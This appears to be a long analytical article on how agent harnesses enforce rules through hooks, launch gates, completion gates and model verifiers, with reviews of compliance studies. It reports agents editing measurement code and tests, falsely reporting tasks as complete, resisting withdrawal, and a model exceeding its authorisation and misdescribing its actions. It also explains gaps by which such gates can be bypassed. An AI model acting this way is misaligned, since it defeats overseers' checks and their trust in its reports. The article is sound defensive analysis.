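A hash stored next to a file protects it mainly against accidental changes, because anyone who can rewrite both can make them match again. The tool's log has the same weakness, even though each entry contains the hash of the one before. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but someone can remove the last entry and adjust the separate file that records the log's length. Git's history would still show the change unless they rewrote that too. The tool therefore sends each plan's hash to OpenTimestamps, which records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain,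 where the author can't alter them.

The timestamp gives the latest date on which someone could have written the plan, but it can't show that the plan came before the experiment. As *prereg* puts it, "a timestamp bounds when something existed, never when work began". An agent could run the experiment, look at the results and then freeze a plan that predicts them. A launch block that keeps the agent off the computers until it has frozen a plan stops it from running the experiment on them first.

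Some evidence also needs an expiry date. An approved fare or budget, for example, can go out of date even when no file changes. A test record tied to a commit needs no date if the test depends only on the code, because the record stops matching when the code changes. The strictest case is a single-use confirmation, which expires at the first attempted write.

Required artifacts and launch blocks don't help if the agent can change the program that checks the evidence. cybertronai reports that its agents sometimes edited the code that measured their experiments, including `tracker.py` and `harness.py`. A hook now refuses edits to `tracker.py` and three other files. It allows edits to `harness.py` because people and agents have to change that file when they add a new method. A written rule and human review cover those edits instead. The documentation suggests locking files only on experiment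 branches, which would allow legitimate edits and block the others.

Tests raise the same problem, since an agent that may edit them can satisfy "all tests pass" by deleting any that fail. A gate can avoid this by taking the tests from a branch the agent can't change, but then the agent can't add tests for new features without someone else's approval.

### A launch block for an experiment runner

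An artifact requirement works only if the agent can't take the step without the artifact. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that saved notes about its mistakes and then ignored them. Meiklejohn hoped that a check in code, which he called a permit gate, would force the agent to comply, but the gate failed because using it was optional.

Suppose a team lets an agent run training experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. It wants the agent to write a plan first, try a short version of the experiment and get approval for the cost. The agent can write code and plans, but only a separate program, the launcher, holds the password for the computing cluster. To start an experiment, the agent sends the launcher a commit, the locations of the plan and configuration, and the number of an approval:

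```text
launch(commit, plan, config, approval_id):
    P = sha256(contents of plan at commit)
    C = sha256(contents of config at commit)
    problems = []

    if freezes has no record with hash P:
        add "plan not frozen" to problems

    test = latest record in tests for (commit, C)
    if test is missing or test.exit_code != 0:
        add "no passing short test of this commit" to problems

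    lock approval_id:
        a = approvals[approval_id]
        if a is missing, used or expired,
           or a.covers != (commit, P, C):
            add "no valid budget approval" to problems

        if problems is not empty:
            return refuse(problems)

        mark a as used

    start job(commit, config, spending_cap = a.limit)
```

The agent can request each of the three records but can't write any of them. A freeze tool writes the record in `freezes` after checking that the plan contains a hypothesis, a measure of success and a rule for deciding the outcome. The launcher runs the short test itself, for fifty training steps on a clean copy of the commit, and stores the exit code in `tests`. A person creates each entry in `approvals` on a page that requires their own login. If any check crashes, the function never reaches its last line, so the launch stays blocked.

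On Monday the agent freezes its plan and commits the code as `7be2`. The short test passes, and a colleague approves $400 for that commit, plan and configuration. The approval is valid for 24 hours. Before launching, the agent notices a mistake in how the code saves its results. It fixes the mistake, commits the new version as `a41c` and asks the launcher to start it.

The plan hasn't changed, so its hash still matches the freeze record. But the test record and the approval both belong to `7be2`, so the launcher reports the two problems together and starts nothing. The approval stays unused, because the function marks it as used only after every check has passed. The block is justified even for such a small repair, because a new mistake in the code that saves results could waste the whole run.

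The agent now requests a short test of `a41c`, which passes, and asks for new approval. The approval page shows the colleague the four lines that differ between the two commits, and she approves $400 again. This time the launcher finds all three records. It marks the approval as used and starts the job with a $400 cap, which the cluster enforces. If the agent accidentally sends the request twice, the launcher refuses the second one. The lock ensures this even if both arrive at once.

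If the cluster reports an error when the job should start, the agent has to get another approval, just as the airline agent needed another confirmation. Requiring a new approval makes more sense here, because a start request that times out may still have started a job.

Tying records to the whole commit also causes some pointless refusals. Fixing a typo in the README creates a new commit, which invalidates both the test and the approval. The team could hash only the files the job uses, but someone would then have to keep a complete list of them, and changes to any file missing from the list would get through untested.

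If the checks are quick, a gate can run them when the agent proposes the step, so no stored record is needed. dojogenesis' *Claude Code · Hook Cookbook* includes a hook for `git tag`, the command that marks a version for release. The hook blocks the tag if the tests, the code-style check or the end-to-end checks fail. Checks that take hours would exceed Claude Code's default time limit for hooks, so a stored record is more practical for them.

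*prereg* has a launch block for publishing a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. An agent can upload a private draft without permission, since the user can delete it. Registering the draft is irreversible, so someone must type a phrase that names the draft, and the tool accepts the phrase only from a terminal. For unattended use, the command must include the draft's ID and the user must have set a particular environment variable to 1.

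The ID ties the command to one draft, but it doesn't show that a person approved that draft, because an agent that can run the command can also supply both values. The documentation calls the arrangement "a guard against accidents, not a security boundary" and identifies the real barrier as the registry's access token, which the user can keep in a password manager that asks for a fingerprint at every use. The launcher's cluster password needs the same protection, because an agent that could read it could bypass the launcher.

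### Refusing "done"

Agents also report work as finished when it isn't. A completion gate applies the same idea to the end of a task and blocks the agent from finishing until, for example, the tests pass. In Claude Code this is usually a `Stop` hook that runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model. cybertronai had not yet added such a hook but judged that it would have caught several problems in a single session.

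A `Stop` hook also runs when the model pauses to ask the user a question, so a simple hook would send the agent back to work when it needs an answer. The team can attach the gate to `TaskCompleted` instead, but that doesn't help if the agent never marks the task as complete.

The gate can also trap the agent in a loop if the tests depend on a server that is down or the agent can't solve the problem. Claude Code passes each `Stop` hook a field called `stop_hook_active`, which is true if a hook has already made the model continue. Anthropic advises hook authors to check this field and let the agent stop if it is true. This prevents the loop but weakens the gate, because the agent can stop with the tests still failing after one more attempt.

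Claude Code's limit of eight blocks doesn't end every loop, because an agent that edits a file after each block never reaches the limit. When the hook uses a model to judge whether the work is complete, that model can also mark the condition as impossible, and Claude Code then lets the turn end.

A better arrangement separates stopping from being done:

```text
on_stop(session):
    code = hash of the project's files
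    result = run_tests()

    if result.exit_code == 0:
        record(code, "passed")
        return allow_stop

    session.refusals += 1
    if session.refusals == 5:
        record(code, "unfinished")
        notify_person(result.failures)
        return allow_stop

    return continue_with(result.failures)
```

The agent gets four more chances to fix the tests. After the fifth failure it can stop, but the gate records the work as unfinished and notifies a person. A second gate on merging or deployment requires a "passed" record for the same code, so the agent can't get unfinished work through by stopping early. The second gate is also needed because `Stop` hooks don't run when the user interrupts the session or a model connection error ends it.

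The agent can meet the condition and still break the product if the tests miss the fault. After Meiklejohn got his permit gate working, an agent added an animation of bursting hearts to his app's live chat. The change broke a basic rule of React, the app's interface library, in a component that wraps nearly every page. The gate didn't test for this, and the app went down.

### Practitioners' records

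Two people have published accounts of why they replaced written rules with hooks. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither compares the project with a similar one that kept its written rules.

*Claude Code Is a Horrible Scientist* covers Carter's nine months of trading research, content production and automation with Claude Code. At the busiest times he ran seven to twelve sessions at once, and in one five-day period the system logged 456 collisions between sessions working on the same copy of the code. He now has 148 hooks and 43 postmortems (written analyses of failures). He had Claude compile the account from the system's logs.

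He made the change because agents usually, but not always, followed the rules in their instruction file. In his words, "instructions decay, enforcement doesn't". He turned prohibitions into hooks that block a tool call, and rules about answers into hooks that block delivery of the response. He also enforces which of his three machines each job may run on.

When Carter checked his gates against their logs, he found hooks that had fired about 8,000 times without catching a real problem, and he removed them. He gives no matching figure for the hooks he kept, so we can't tell from his post how often those were right. A gate should record each refusal, because without the logs he could not have found the useless hooks.

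The economist Scott Cunningham, who writes the newsletter causalinf, had instructed Claude to produce every table and figure from a saved, numbered script so that he could reproduce it later. Claude ran 3,000 permutations of a statistical test overnight and gave him a figure, but it had typed the analysis directly into the terminal and saved neither a script nor the results. When he asked for a better title the next day, Claude couldn't change it, and he had to run everything again.

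Cunningham concluded that a written rule fails because the model has to remember it while working on something else. He has built five hooks, including `no-off-book-exhibit` and `no-stale-canon`, and has so far explained one, `protect-raw-data`, which enforces the rule "don't edit the raw data". Like the hook on `deploy/production`, it checks the destination of each write, and it directs Claude to a folder for derived data instead. He started with this rule because a single unnoticed edit to the source data would cast doubt on every number he calculated from it.

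He let the hooks fail open because an earlier tool of his had sent Claude into an endless round of checking, and he didn't want a broken hook to stop his work. That is hard to reconcile with his stated aim of making edits to the raw data impossible. A reader pointed out a larger gap. Claude could write an R script that overwrites the data when it runs, and the hook would check only the command that starts the script. The reader suggested making the data folder read-only in the operating system and not giving Claude the administrator rights to change it back.

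## The case for better instructions

Cunningham's written rule against editing the raw data also covers edits made through an R script, which his hook would miss. Supporters of better instructions argue that a model which understands a rule can apply it to cases nobody listed and adapt when a customer asks for something unexpected. They also blame many lapses on badly written rules, such as those that state a goal but leave out the steps, and they expect newer models to make fewer of the remaining mistakes.

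Most written rules have no ready-made control to replace them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for matching built-in controls in Claude Code, such as a permission rule or a sandbox. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how close the match had to be. Developers could write custom hooks for some of the others, so fewer rules have to stay as text than these figures suggest. But many projects already depend on text. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active code repositories had a CLAUDE.md in their top folder or an AGENTS.md, a similar file that many other agents read.

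### Five designs for a library agent

The most detailed kind of instruction is a standard operating procedure, or SOP, which sets out a task step by step in ordinary language. Amazon's teams have written thousands of SOPs for agents, covering jobs from code review to incident response. They use the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY, taken from internet standards, to distinguish requirements, recommendations and options.

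Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, which develops Strands, compared an SOP with four other designs in Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*. The agent is a chatbot that renews library books. Its five tools look up the customer's card number, list the customer's books, check whether the library has recalled a book, renew a book and send a confirmation. It has four rules to follow:

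- Check the book's status and look up the card number before renewing, and send a confirmation afterwards.
- Renew for no more than 30 days.
- Use the customer's real card number in the renewal request.
- Stay positive and encouraging about learning.

The first design used a prompt that described the agent as a helpful librarian and gave it no rules. The second had a short summary of the four rules, and the third had the full written procedure. The fourth used Strands' steering hooks to check tool calls and replies. The fifth was a workflow graph, which splits the job among specialised agents and fixes the paths between them.

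Liguori ran each design 100 times on each of six scenarios, for a total of 600 runs per design. The last two rows of the table give the average number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) per run.

| Scenario | No rules | Short rules | Written procedure | Steering hooks | Workflow graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Customer asks for 90 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
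| Recalled book | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Customer gives the wrong card number | 0% | 57% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Customer asks the agent to be rude | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Customer asks which books they have | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| **All runs** | **15.7%** | **82.5%** | **99.8%** | **100.0%** | **80.8%** |
| Input tokens | 1,870 | 2,329 | 9,879 | 3,346 | 3,116 |
| Output tokens | 401 | 430 | 459 | 598 | 1,125 |

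With the short rules, the agent failed mostly by skipping steps. In 43% of the 105 failed runs, it renewed the book without checking its status, and in 40% it left out the confirmation. The prompt stated that recalled books can't be renewed, but the agent didn't always infer that it had to check the status first. The written procedure made that check an explicit step, much as Vincent's prompt gate turned "verify" into "have URLs in hand".

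Awkward customers seem to have made the omissions worse. The agent failed 43 of the 100 runs in which the customer gave a wrong card number, but it used a customer's wrong number only about 6% of the time. Most of the 43 failures must have had another cause, probably that the agent dealt with the card and then missed a routine step.

The workflow graph shows what supporters of instructions dislike about fixed structure. It passed 96.6% of the runs that involved a renewal, but only 2% of those where the customer just wanted to know which books they had. Its designer could add a node that separates questions from renewals, but a customer who asks to see their books and renew all of them would then need another path. An agent with a written procedure can work out the order of the steps itself.

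Liguori's title counts prompts among the failures, but the written procedure is also a prompt, and it failed once in 600 runs. A design with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 600 would still get a perfect score with probability

(1 − 1/600)^600 ≈ 0.37,

so the experiment can't separate the procedure from the steering hooks. A perfect score in 600 runs doesn't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.5% either, because a design with that rate would pass every run about 5% of the time.

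The measurable difference between the procedure and steering is cost. The procedure used about three times as many input tokens because the model had to read the whole document on every request. A run with the procedure costs about twice as much as one with steering if output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, which is the upper end of the range Liguori gives.

Coded checks alone also don't account for the perfect score. In the steering design, ordinary code checked the order of the steps and the card number, but a second model evaluated the tone, and a policy engine outside the agent enforced the 30-day limit. The hooks also work partly by instruction. When the agent tries to renew a book too early, the hook cancels the call and returns an instruction to check the status first. The model gets the instruction when it needs it, and the hook still blocks the call if the model doesn't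 follow it.

The renewal handler Liguori prints has gaps that the six scenarios didn't expose. It accepts a status check on any book, even if the agent is about to renew a different one. If the agent has checked two books and one is recalled, the handler refuses to renew either. If the agent never looked up the card number, the handler skips the comparison and allows the renewal. A careful programmer could fix all three gaps, but they appeared in a demonstration with five tools and four rules, from a vendor testing its own product. The small scale also limits how far the procedure's good result can be generalized, because most deployed agents have many more rules to follow.

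### More rules, longer conversations

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how compliance changes as the number of rules grows. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a required first word and lists of words to use or avoid. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 93.8% of its essays. That share fell to 75.0% with 20 rules, 23.8% with 40 and zero with 80. No other model exceeded 1.9% with 80 rules.

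Some of this decline comes from small lapses adding up, as they did for the agent that kept a rule on 98% of occasions. If Sonnet 5's lapses were independent, its score with 10 rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of the essays with 80 rules would still have been perfect (0.938^8 ≈ 0.60), but none of the 160 were. So each rule became harder to follow as others were added, or the rules interfered with each other, since a short essay has limited room for required words. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) similarly reports that models followed individual instructions fairly reliably, but the share of answers that satisfied all of them fell as the number of instructions grew.

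Better formatting didn't help much. Eliav presented the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and none was reliably best. Moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other. Developers therefore have to test such changes on the model they use.

Supporters can object that an essay has to satisfy every rule at once, whereas a library agent needs only a few rules at each step. Tests on more realistic instructions give mixed results. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews two from 2025. In AgentIF, which takes long instructions from real agent applications, the best model followed every part in fewer than 30% of cases. In AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria each, GPT-5 met all the criteria in 77.9%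 of cases. Both results predate the current models.

Models also follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer. The same review covers SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to keep to a user's constraints for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In an older test with conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding rules scattered through the conversation, and a harness can help by repeating a rule when it applies.

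Kutomanov also proposes measuring a model's instruction capacity, the number of rules it can follow at a chosen level of accuracy. The test rules are as simple as possible, each telling the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 of them while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19. Developers can't yet measure a real policy in these units, but the measure could eventually show when a prompt is overloaded.

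Eliav also tested the effect of document length by asking models about invented facts in texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Every model was close to perfect up to 64,000 tokens, but at 512,000 tokens Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of the questions correctly, depending on the format. Many of its errors were refusals to answer. This experiment tested whether the models could find facts, so it gives only indirect evidence about following rules.

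Mann (2026), *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Mechanical Hook*, an account that the software user Merlin Mann had Claude Code write, describes an overloaded set of instructions, with 120 explicit rules in about 140,000 words of documentation. An internal audit of 166 sessions found 25% to 40% compliance with written rules, and about 95% once the same rules became blocking hooks. The audit had no controls, and the account gives little detail about the scoring. One hook blocks replies that contain any of 79 phrases such as "my best guess", but the agent can still guess without using those phrases. Mann kept some rules as text because he couldn't mechanise them, including those on tone and when to ask permission.

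### Instruction files in coding agents

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found no sign that the length of an instruction file affected compliance, although Anthropic advises keeping these files short. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, McMillan tested different versions of the file with a single rule, which required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file and in 64.0% with a 500-line file. Moving the rule within the file made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file that contradicted it.

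This could be consistent with Eliav's results. McMillan added lines of project guidance around one rule and scored only that rule, while Eliav added rules that all applied to the same answer. The number of demands on each answer may matter more than the length of the file.

The file had an effect, since the agent never added the comment without it. But following the rule takes no judgement, and the agent still broke it in roughly a third of the functions. Across the five tasks, compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent had to rework an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it built a reusable button. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session, though not steadily and not on every task. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so another experiment needs to confirm it. A gate for this rule would be easy to write, because a program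 can check for the comment.

The comparison between models is only weak evidence that more capable models will solve the problem. With the same file, Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%, although Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let it think for longer. It also sometimes asked a question instead of writing code, and McMillan left those sessions out of the score.

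In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rules. They gave twelve models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread across the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions and other places an agent reads. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules they had a chance to apply, with Opus 4.7 scoring highest.

Some of that compliance was a coincidence, because a model may do what a rule requires by default. To find these cases, the researchers ran tasks without the rule. Every model did worse on rules that went against the default, which are the rules that most need writing down, and the best score fell to 78.6%.

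About 77% of the failures were omissions, like the library agent's forgotten confirmation, mainly because most of the rules required the agent to do something. The agents broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of those that banned an action or set a maximum.

The exact scores are uncertain because 86.8% of the verdicts involved a model judge. When Huang and colleagues compared it with a different judge on a sample, the two agreed only 62.1% of the time. Model judges can also greatly overstate compliance. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which a judge put full compliance at 65.7%, while a program measured 21.3%.

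An agent can also do damage by following its instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and scored their code with hidden tests. One rule required idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Another required the agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify such keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

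In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the work complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests, although its own tests passed. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, ran each combination only once and wrote hidden tests that favour the task, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Codex CLI was running a recent model, gpt-6.1-sol, but even a stronger model can't determine which of two conflicting rules the file's author considers more important. The author could fix this by adding a sentence to the file that states which one takes priority.

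### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Instructions did worst when they required the agent to give up its work. Many open-source projects now have rules for contributions written by AI. Some ban these contributions, and others require the agent to disclose its role, run certain checks or leave a step to a person. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 real software problems from 49 projects with such rules.

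The agents opened the relevant policy file on their own in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting projects where the harness loaded the rule automatically. To fix this, the researchers copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md, which every agent read at the start. Disclosure then rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. The rule about running checks hardly changed the agents' behaviour until the researchers sent a follow-up message, after the work was done, naming the broken clause. With that message, 90% to 100% of runs complied, depending on the agent.

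Neither approach worked well for bans. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. After a message that quoted the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its contribution, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The few tests of rules that reserved a step for a person had similar results, apart from three successes by an agent running DeepSeek.

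The user's request was to fix the problem, so a ban in the project's files contradicted it. The agents also only prepared a contribution in a sandbox, and a user is free to fix their own copy of a project that bans AI contributions. The first refusals to stop may therefore show that the agents put the user first. That explanation fits less well after a direct request to withdraw. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily extend their work but resist undoing it, perhaps because training rewards them for finished tasks. They haven't tested this idea, but they advise projects to enforce bans outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the merge.

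OpenAI had a related problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also described its actions inaccurately.

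The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it could carry on without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope.

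Neither report gives measurements, so it isn't clear how much worse the model was, and OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause. Still, the newer model was better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting their limits, which counts against the expectation that capability alone will close the gap. A team that relies on written limits has to test them again whenever it changes models, even if the new model scores higher on everything else.

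## The case for verifiers and approvers that use judgement

Whether an agent has stayed within its authorisation depends on what the user asked for, and no database field records that. Supporters of judgement agree that a limit stated only in the prompt can fail, and they also want a check outside the agent. But they think many rules worth enforcing need interpretation, so they put a judge inside the gate. The judge can be a model verifier (a second model call that evaluates the proposed step), a person, or a model that passes difficult cases to a person.

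*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that software can check only 14 of them from the proposed call alone. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on the result of an earlier lookup. Ten of those 29 don't need judgement, because a gate can check them against a recorded lookup result, such as whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The remaining 19, or 44% of all the requirements, depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said to each other. For example, a verifier may need to know whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer agreed after seeing the details.

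### What the judge has to see

Kang and colleagues also prove that a guard which ignores the conversation can't avoid certain errors. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and Y a variable that is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the call complies, given both H and A. A guard that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and its lowest possible average squared error is

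min E[(Y − g(A))²] = E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the extra error from ignoring the history. Suppose identical booking calls follow a clear "yes" from the customer half the time and no confirmation the other half. With the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. Without it, the guard can do no better than score every call 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 however much computation it does on the call itself.

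The proof shows that a gate needs access to the conversation, but code can search a conversation too. For some banking actions, for example, the NOMOS gate searches the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". A match can establish that the user asked for some change, but not which one. Kang and colleagues object that such keyword lists fail when a customer phrases the request differently.

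### Model verifiers in Claude Code and PolicyGuard

Claude Code offers two kinds of hook that use a model. A prompt-based hook sends the developer's question and the event data to a Claude model, which answers with `ok` set to true or false. If the hook runs before a tool call and the answer is false, the harness denies the call and, by default, ends the turn. The developer can instead have the harness return the model's reason to the agent so it can adjust. The model gets one call and no tools, so it can't open the transcript to check what the user approved. Anthropic recommends this type only when the event data is enough to decide.

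An agent-based hook starts a subagent that can read files, search code and use other tools for up to 50 turns before returning an answer. This suits questions such as whether a change fixes the reported fault. Anthropic still labels these hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production.

PolicyGuard's verifier checks only calls that change data, which on the airline desk means six tools. For each call, it receives the proposed action, the written policy, the conversation itself with its tool results, and a checklist for that tool. The booking checklist includes whether the agent searched for flights, offered insurance, and got an explicit yes to a full summary. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. A block comes with a short message about what to do next, such as asking the customer about insurance.

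A model wrote the checklists from the policy, and they contain mistakes. One allows gold members in business class three free bags, but the policy allows four. The verifier is therefore told to treat the checklist as advice and the policy as the authority.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and verifier. They compared it with ToolGuard, which turns the policy into Python checks that can't read the conversation. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

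| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. With the verifier, every agent handled all 24 correctly in all four runs. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 and Gemini solved as many as before, and Sonnet solved 15 instead of 13. ToolGuard cut Sonnet's total on those tasks to five because it blocked legitimate changes. The benefit may not extend far beyond this desk, since PolicyGuard added only one solved task out of 114 in both retail and telecom.

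A separate verifier also did better than self-review. GPT 5.4's pass^4 was 50% when it reviewed its own proposed calls, and 58% when a second copy of the model reviewed them with the same policy and checklist. The comparison used one model, and the difference was four tasks.

In another test, the researchers removed the dialogue from a version of the verifier that had no checklist. Without it, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the dialogue. The policy requires the customer's confirmation, and the verifier could no longer find any. This confirms that the verifier needs the dialogue, but it doesn't measure how well the verifier interprets it.

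Sonnet's verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held $200, enough for a $192 fare difference, but the tool then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. A program could have looked up the balance. Gemini's verifier blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of the single word "yes". Gemini had completed that task in all four runs without the verifier, but succeeded only once with it. This second mistake is harder to excuse, because avoiding such literal readings is the main reason to use a model.

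A persuasive customer can also influence a model verifier. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard handled 21 of the 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four runs, down from 24. It still did better than the agent without a verifier, which handled 18.

### The price of a second opinion

Yu and colleagues built their own version of the PolicyGuard verifier and compared it with their coded gate on the airline desk. The average conversation took 74% longer with the verifier (37.1 seconds) than with the gate (21.3 seconds). Over 250 simulated conversations, the verifier made 347 model calls, one for each proposed change. The gate made none and took microseconds per decision.

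The 74% applies to one implementation on short conversations. In Kang and colleagues' tests, PolicyGuard made the average task take 40% longer with GPT 5.4 and 66% longer with Gemini than with no check, partly because blocks led to extra conversation. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as verifier, the delay almost disappeared, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%. The full GPT 5.4 verifier added about one cent per conversation. An airline could probably accept this delay and expense, since an agent proposes only one or two changes per customer. Both would be much greater for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session if a model checked each one.

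The delay and the number of calls don't show whether the verifier made good decisions. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in task success between the verifier and the gate. The verifier's pass^5 was 38% and the gate's was 32%, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The benchmark's scoring may also understate a verifier's advantage, because an agent can pass without asking for the customer's consent. When the verifier was a model running on the researchers' own hardware, pass^5 dropped to 16%, significantly below the gate's. A company that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider therefore has to test the model it can use.

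### An audit of a model judge

Yu and colleagues' audit of a model judge gives more direct evidence about the quality of its decisions. To check a program they had written to count policy violations in transcripts, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations leading up to 160 state-changing calls, along with the policy clauses the program covered. The judge and the program disagreed on 77 of the calls, about as often as chance would predict. The researchers then used the recorded data to investigate each disagreement.

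In 30 cases, the judge was wrong about a fact that the transcript settled. It decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour cancellation window. It also objected that passengers might already have flown part of a trip when every flight was still in the future.

These 30 errors show that a capable model can misread dates even when given the whole record. They don't give the judge's overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included many suspected violations and the researchers investigated only disagreements, so they would have missed any call that both the judge and the program got wrong. Yu and colleagues see the errors as a case for a coded gate over a model verifier. The errors are a good reason to let code handle dates and sums, but they are much weaker evidence about rules that code can't check.

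Another 43 disagreements were about interpretation. Of these, 24 were about whether one "yes" covers several announced changes, which is for the airline to decide. The other 19 were about whether the agent had properly listed the details before asking for confirmation. The program didn't test this requirement because the researchers considered it impossible to check mechanically, while the judge at least tried to apply it.

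The judge also found three real violations that the program had missed, including a refund to the wrong card, and one case remained unresolved. Yu and colleagues added two rules to the program as a result. A model judge can therefore help find gaps in coded rules even if nobody trusts it to block calls.

### Splitting the check between code and a model

*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a "decision gate" called JevAct that divides each check between code and a model. When the agent proposes a step that would change data or hand the customer over to a human, a trigger flags it. The system checks the flagged step, then either runs it or returns it to the agent with feedback.

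Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 uses the policy to write three things for each tool. A Python function computes facts from the records, such as the hours since booking. A set of yes/no questions covers the conversation, such as whether the user asked to cancel or only enquired about it. A logical rule then combines the answers, because a cancellation may be allowed on any one of several grounds. The model wrote 86 questions for the airline's six tools. The researchers dropped 17 that flagged more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, reasoning that real violations are rarer than that.

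The judge, Kev-27B, is a decision model. It writes no explanation and only returns a probability for each of the fixed answers. For a question where "yes" is the acceptable answer, let pᵢ be the probability it gives to "yes". Let V be the list of violations found by the code and B the logical rule:

qᵢ = no if pᵢ ≤ 0.05, and yes otherwise;

flag the call if V is not empty or B(q₁, …, qₙ) is false.

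The system objects to a call only when Kev, the judge, gives a probability of 5% or lower that a condition is met, such as the user having asked to cancel. A 30% probability therefore counts as a yes. This threshold keeps false blocks rare but lets many incorrect calls through. On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and two of the 159 correct ones, so its precision was 94% but it missed about two thirds of the incorrect calls. The threshold wasn't the only reason, because 42 of the incorrect calls failed none of the compiled questions. A call can comply with the airline's policy and still differ from what the customer requested.

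JevAct can return a proposed change to the agent only twice. The third proposal runs unchecked, even if the code found a violation in the first two. This limit prevents endless loops, but an agent that keeps trying can still carry out a forbidden action. For an irreversible step, a developer would need to end the sequence with a refusal or a person's decision.

On the telecom desk, where agents often give up too early, pass^3 rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent Claude model in the test, improved from 74.6% to 82.5%. But the telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On the airline desk, pass^3 rose for four agents and fell for two.

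The researchers also tested parts of the system separately, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run of each airline task:

| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
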